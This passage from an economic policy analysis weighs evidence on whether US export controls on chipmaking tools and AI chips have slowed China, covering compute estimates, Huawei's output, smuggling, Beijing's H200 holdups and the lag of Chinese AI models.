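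The best statistical evidence for this comes from a 2007 rule in which BIS restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. BIS had planned to cover 77 product codes but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese companies that had been importing the 18 dropped products as a natural comparison group for those that had been importing the 59 restricted ones.

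Companies that lost access to the restricted goods increased research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers of those goods more than quadrupled patent applications for related technology. Imports of the goods from all countries fell by 55%, so sellers in other countries did not make up for the lost supply, which left unmet demand that Chinese suppliers could serve.

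This is much stronger evidence than a chart of growing Chinese market share, but it has weaknesses. BIS considered military value, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same products when it chose the 18 to drop, so the importers of those products may have differed from the others in ways that affect innovation. Patent applications measure effort and paperwork better than they measure working products. And a company that can replace an industrial component may still be unable to replace an ASML machine.

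### The reply

Defenders of the controls say critics use the wrong counterfactual. Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, raises the concern in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* that controls push China to abandon American technology faster, though he concedes there is little evidence of how much. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, replying to him for CSIS, point out that China's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls. They say the relevant question is whether China would have advanced faster or slower without the controls.

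Free access to foreign technology can also build competitors. China came to dominate solar panels and the machines that make them without any American controls on that equipment, and Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now sell to its rivals. Before October 2022, American companies could also sell parts and expertise to Chinese toolmakers. The controls cut off much of that help, and listed companies can lose American research partners too. But the controls also made local tools more attractive, which helps Chinese toolmakers. Liu and colleagues' result for 2007 doesn't show whether the lost help or the added demand matters more for today's equipment.

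Even if the controls help Chinese toolmakers grow, they can still leave Chinese factories with fewer tools. Suppose the controls raise Chinese toolmakers' output from 10 units to 20 but reduce imports of advanced tools from 50 to 15. Chinese toolmakers would double their sales, but Chinese factories would have 35 units instead of 60. The gap closes as domestic tools improve, so this argument weakens over time.

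It also fails if the imports continue. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that Chinese factories are starting to make near-frontier chips on several hundred older foreign lithography machines. If so, the equipment China was still allowed to buy is a more urgent problem than its domestic toolmakers.

### Evidence that could settle it

National totals cannot show whether export controls or Beijing's own plans are driving the growth of Chinese toolmakers, because the toolmakers should grow in either case. But if controls speed up substitution, Chinese companies should gain share sooner in the kinds of tool that Washington restricted than in similar kinds it did not. If Beijing's plans are driving the growth, restricted and unrestricted tools should follow the 2015 targets about equally.

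Suppose the Chinese share of a restricted type of etching tool rises from 5% to 20%, while the share of an unrestricted type rises from 15% to 25%. The difference-in-differences estimate is 5 percentage points, a third of the total gain for the restricted tool. This estimate would probably be too low, because the controls also raise the Chinese share of the unrestricted tools used for comparison. YMTC's campaign shows that factories replace tools they only expect to lose.

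Analysts should count the chipmaking machines in use rather than those in customs records, because so many of the recorded machines went into storage. They should also measure how many working chips a Chinese tool produces per hour and how many of its critical parts are still foreign. If a Chinese toolmaker doubles its sales by assembling Japanese and German components, its market share overstates how much foreign technology it has replaced.

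The defense bill before Congress may soon provide a better test than any past rule, because it would tighten limits on several specific kinds of advanced tool and leave others alone. If BIS recorded the Chinese share of each kind before the law took effect, economists could compare the restricted and unrestricted kinds a few years later. The baseline should predate December 8, when the bill became public.

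## Estimating effects on Chinese computing power and AI

Chinese developers get computing power by buying foreign chips legally, buying Chinese chips, buying smuggled chips or renting chips abroad. An evaluator has to count all four sources, because a control that closes one can push developers to another. ChinaTalk added up all four through roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Largest part |
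|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | H20s (224,000) |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Huawei (701,000) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Nvidia chips from 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Southeast Asian data centers |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal chip sales is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The figure for rented computing power is the least reliable because it depends more on guesswork. ChinaTalk's analyst started with known projects, such as a cluster for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, guessed the size of others, and then raised the estimate to account for projects nobody has found.

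The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, about 2.2 to 4 million is closer to a 90% range.

ChinaTalk also made a demand-side estimate by counting the workloads of Chinese AI companies instead of their chips, and again got about 2.8 million. The match is reassuring but partly luck, because ChinaTalk considers its figures accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

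Chinese officials also publish totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a figure of 788 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) for June 2025, using 16-bit numbers. That equals about 800,000 H100s, each of which does 989 trillion of these operations per second. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech giving an end-of-year figure of 1,590 exaflops, or 1.6 million H100s on the same basis. This is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but a doubling in six months suggests the two official counts cover different things.

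For scale, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### Are a third of the chips smuggled?

Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled and said they would be "roughly a third of China's total compute". The arithmetic works only if "total" excludes rented chips.

Epoch AI doesn't publish the total it used, but it says the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That implies 1.1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to about 1.8 million, of which smuggled chips make up 35% to 37%. With ChinaTalk's larger figures for legally imported and Chinese-made chips, the share is 33%.

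If rented chips count toward the total, smuggled chips' share drops to about 22% (660,000 ÷ 3.05 million). With ChinaTalk's own smuggling estimate, it is 16%. Uncertainty about smuggling affects the share even more than whether rented chips count. Across Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, smuggled chips make up 18% to 54% of the chips in China.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, so analysts estimate the number from its supply of parts. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory and working logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, so whichever part runs out first limits production.

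The supply of logic dies apparently does not limit Huawei's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's advanced factories would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. The new Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. If 35% of them work, 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 5.9 million chips a year (20,000 × 12 × 140 × 0.35 ÷ 2), several times any estimate of Huawei's actual production.

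Memory is scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, of 16 gigabytes each, before the December 2024 controls. It assumes Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes, and used about 122 million on chips up to the end of 2025. One chip in five fails in packaging, and an Ascend 910C needs 128 gigabytes, so the remainder is enough for:

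(166.4 million − 121.6 million) × 0.8 ÷ 128 = 280,000 chips

Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough stockpiled memory for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI adds 750,000 chips with slower memory, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with memory smuggled in 2026. The total for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s in computing power. The smuggling figures are guesses based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

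Published figures for 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, collects most of them.

| Source | Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 |
| McGuire's deliberately high case | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, in 2026 | 800,000 |

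Epoch AI's central estimate now matches the case McGuire included to be generous to Huawei. The comparison with Nvidia still holds, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

On-paper computing power also overstates how well Ascend chips perform. ChinaTalk counts a 910C as 77% of an H100, whereas researchers at DeepSeek found that it performed 60% as well. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, but couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site and went back to Nvidia chips.

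Market share is a worse guide to China's computing power than any of these figures. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year, but they could reach that share without Huawei making any more chips if imports fell far enough.

### What China would have bought

There are at least three ways to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies would have had without the controls.

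A low estimate of China's share is based on spending. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, so the Chinese share of the two countries' spending was about an eighth. A higher estimate is 20% to 25%, which was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The table applies these shares to a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

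| Chinese share without controls | H100-equivalents | Actual total, with rented chips | Actual total, inside China only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.5 million | 12% higher | 28% lower |
| 20% | 4 million | 30% lower | 55% lower |
| 25% | 5 million | 44% lower | 64% lower |

The top row is probably too low, since Chinese companies spend less partly because they can't get the chips. The bottom row is probably too high, because Nvidia's old revenue included gaming cards and came before American companies bought AI chips on today's scale. A cut of about 30% seems plausible, but 15% or a bit more than 40% would be hard to rule out.

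The third method compares the computing power Chinese customers got from the chips they were still allowed to buy with what the same money would have bought without the restriction. According to Epoch AI, they spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 ban and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. By this estimate, the rule that limited them to the H20 reduced the computing power they could buy by half a million H100-equivalents, or 70%.

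That holds for training, but measured by memory speed, those H20s equaled about 1.8 million H100s. This is two and a half times as many H100s as $18 billion would have bought, so companies that wanted the chips for answering users got good value.

Stockpiling before the ban inflated H20 sales, and even without it, those sales would be weak evidence of how many better chips the same customers would have bought.

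### When Beijing became the obstacle

The counterfactual is harder to estimate from the middle of 2025, because the Chinese government started limiting imports too. The US government allowed H20 sales again that July, and the Chinese government then restricted them. In December 2025, McGuire called the Chinese restrictions "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips.

That month Washington cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the better chip, the H200, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Beijing held back most of those chips as well. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without import approval by early November 2026, although Chinese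 technology companies wanted them. Several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue. (At $30,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sales, or it sold them in other quarters, or the reported number is too high.)

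If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing is keeping out more computing power than Chinese companies had legally imported in all the years up to 2025. An evaluator who counted those chips as denied by American controls would credit BIS with the effect of a Chinese decision. McGuire's explanation now looks weaker, because Beijing has turned away large numbers of the chip it was supposedly bargaining for, though it may be holding out for something even better.

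The controls may be part of the reason China has limited imports of H200s. Beijing says it worries about depending on American technology, and four years of American restrictions must have added to that worry. But nobody can say how many H200s China would have let in without those restrictions.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The last step is to estimate how computing power affects what the models can do. The most useful measure is the lag, in months, between the first American model that did as well as the best Chinese model on the same tests and that Chinese model.

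Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many tests. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch also reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points.

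Those last two numbers are consistent if the leading models gained about 24 points a year in 2026. At their earlier pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take seven months. When the leaders speed up like this, the followers can be fewer months behind even though the gap in points has grown.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, found a wider gap. It judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. It also said the gap was growing, but an independent index showed it holding steady, according to The Decoder.

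Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The comparison apparently uses Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. A percentage of an Arena score means little, since the scale has no natural zero. If the leader scored about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is 40 points, and people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, according to Fortune (2026), so people would have preferred the leader's answer about 85% of the time. The gap has really narrowed, but people voting on everyday questions may not notice a difference that would matter a great deal in a week-long programming job.

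In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. An estimate for late 2026 can't be much more precise than four to nine months.

### Why the gap proves so little

Even a drastic cut in computing power should move this measure by only a few months. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, and they keep buying chips, so one that can't match a rival today can do so a little later. As a rough formula:

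delay in months = 12 × ln(cut) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The delay in months is 12 × ln(cut) ÷ ln(yearly growth), where "cut" is the factor by which the controls reduce a developer's computing power and "yearly growth" combines new chips with better methods. If methods improve threefold a year and the developer's stock of chips doubles, yearly growth is sixfold. Halving the developer's computing power then delays it by 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 6, or just under five months, and cutting it to a quarter delays it by about nine. These growth rates are hypothetical, but at any similar rates, a successful control causes a delay no bigger than the ordinary swings in Epoch AI's index.

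Release dates cause some of those swings. If a Chinese developer's model is four months behind at release and the next one comes out six months later, the lag grows to ten months before it drops again.

The controls can also have a large effect even when the gap between the best Chinese and American models is small. Chinese developers train models on the answers of more capable American ones, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from computing power that American companies paid for. Their skilled researchers can learn from published papers and get more out of the chips they have. They also rented perhaps a million H100-equivalents abroad, which the controls did little to stop until November 2026. And a shortage of chips may affect things other than the best model, such as how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run.

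Export controls could hurt Chinese developers more each year even if the rules stay the same. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, so the chips China bought before each ban make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power.

A large gap wouldn't prove that the controls worked either. Chinese developers could fall behind because Beijing keeps H200s in a warehouse, or because American companies get better at blocking distillation.

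### What Chinese developers say

Developers can say directly whether they are short of chips, and several have. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025.

The most specific testimony, from November 2026, concerns Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and usually puts out a major release every six months. The company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the example above, doubling the interval would raise the average lag from seven months to ten, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before.

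This forecast about a complete cutoff came from anonymous sources a week after the remote-access rule took effect. Existing data centers are still in their grace period, and some may get licenses. Moonshot also has a reason to sound alarmed, since Beijing could help by letting in more H200s. But a company that needs investors gains little from rumors that its next model will be late.

Its rival Z.AI has delayed a model for reasons that are hard to separate. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation, which are unrelated to chips, and said the new computing restrictions could now push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

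The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the rule and blocked distillation hitting Chinese developers at the same time. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, both will be possible causes. BIS could try to separate them by comparing developers that rented heavily abroad with those that mostly used chips in China, since blocked distillation should hurt both groups and the rule should hurt mainly the first. The comparison will be imperfect, however, because the first group will start competing for the second group's chips.

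### Efficient training on permitted chips

Critics' best example is V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and said it had trained on 2,048 H800s. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before the ban, so a control that stopped 98% of them would still have left enough to train V3. Critics also argued that engineers who are short of chips learn to work with fewer, and that they keep this skill however many chips they get later.

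Defenders of the controls answer that the first rule should never have allowed exports of the H800, so V3 is evidence that the threshold was badly drawn. They add that efficient methods help everyone, and that a developer with ten times the chips gets ten times the benefit from the same method. McGuire goes further and argues that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage, because China equals or surpasses it in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. That would make chips the only part worth restricting.

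The evidence since then partly supports each side. Huawei made perhaps twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest estimates McGuire could find. But it remains far behind Nvidia, and DeepSeek's failed training run suggests that Huawei's chips are harder to use than their specifications imply. Both points favor the defenders, who also expected the shortage to hold Chinese models back. By the spring of 2026, however, the independent measures showed those models trailing by a steady or shrinking margin.

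Defenders of the controls can best respond that the shortage was never complete. Chinese developers could rent the newest American chips in Malaysia throughout this period, and ChinaTalk estimates that they got more computing power that way than from any other source. They have not yet trained a generation of models without this rented computing power.
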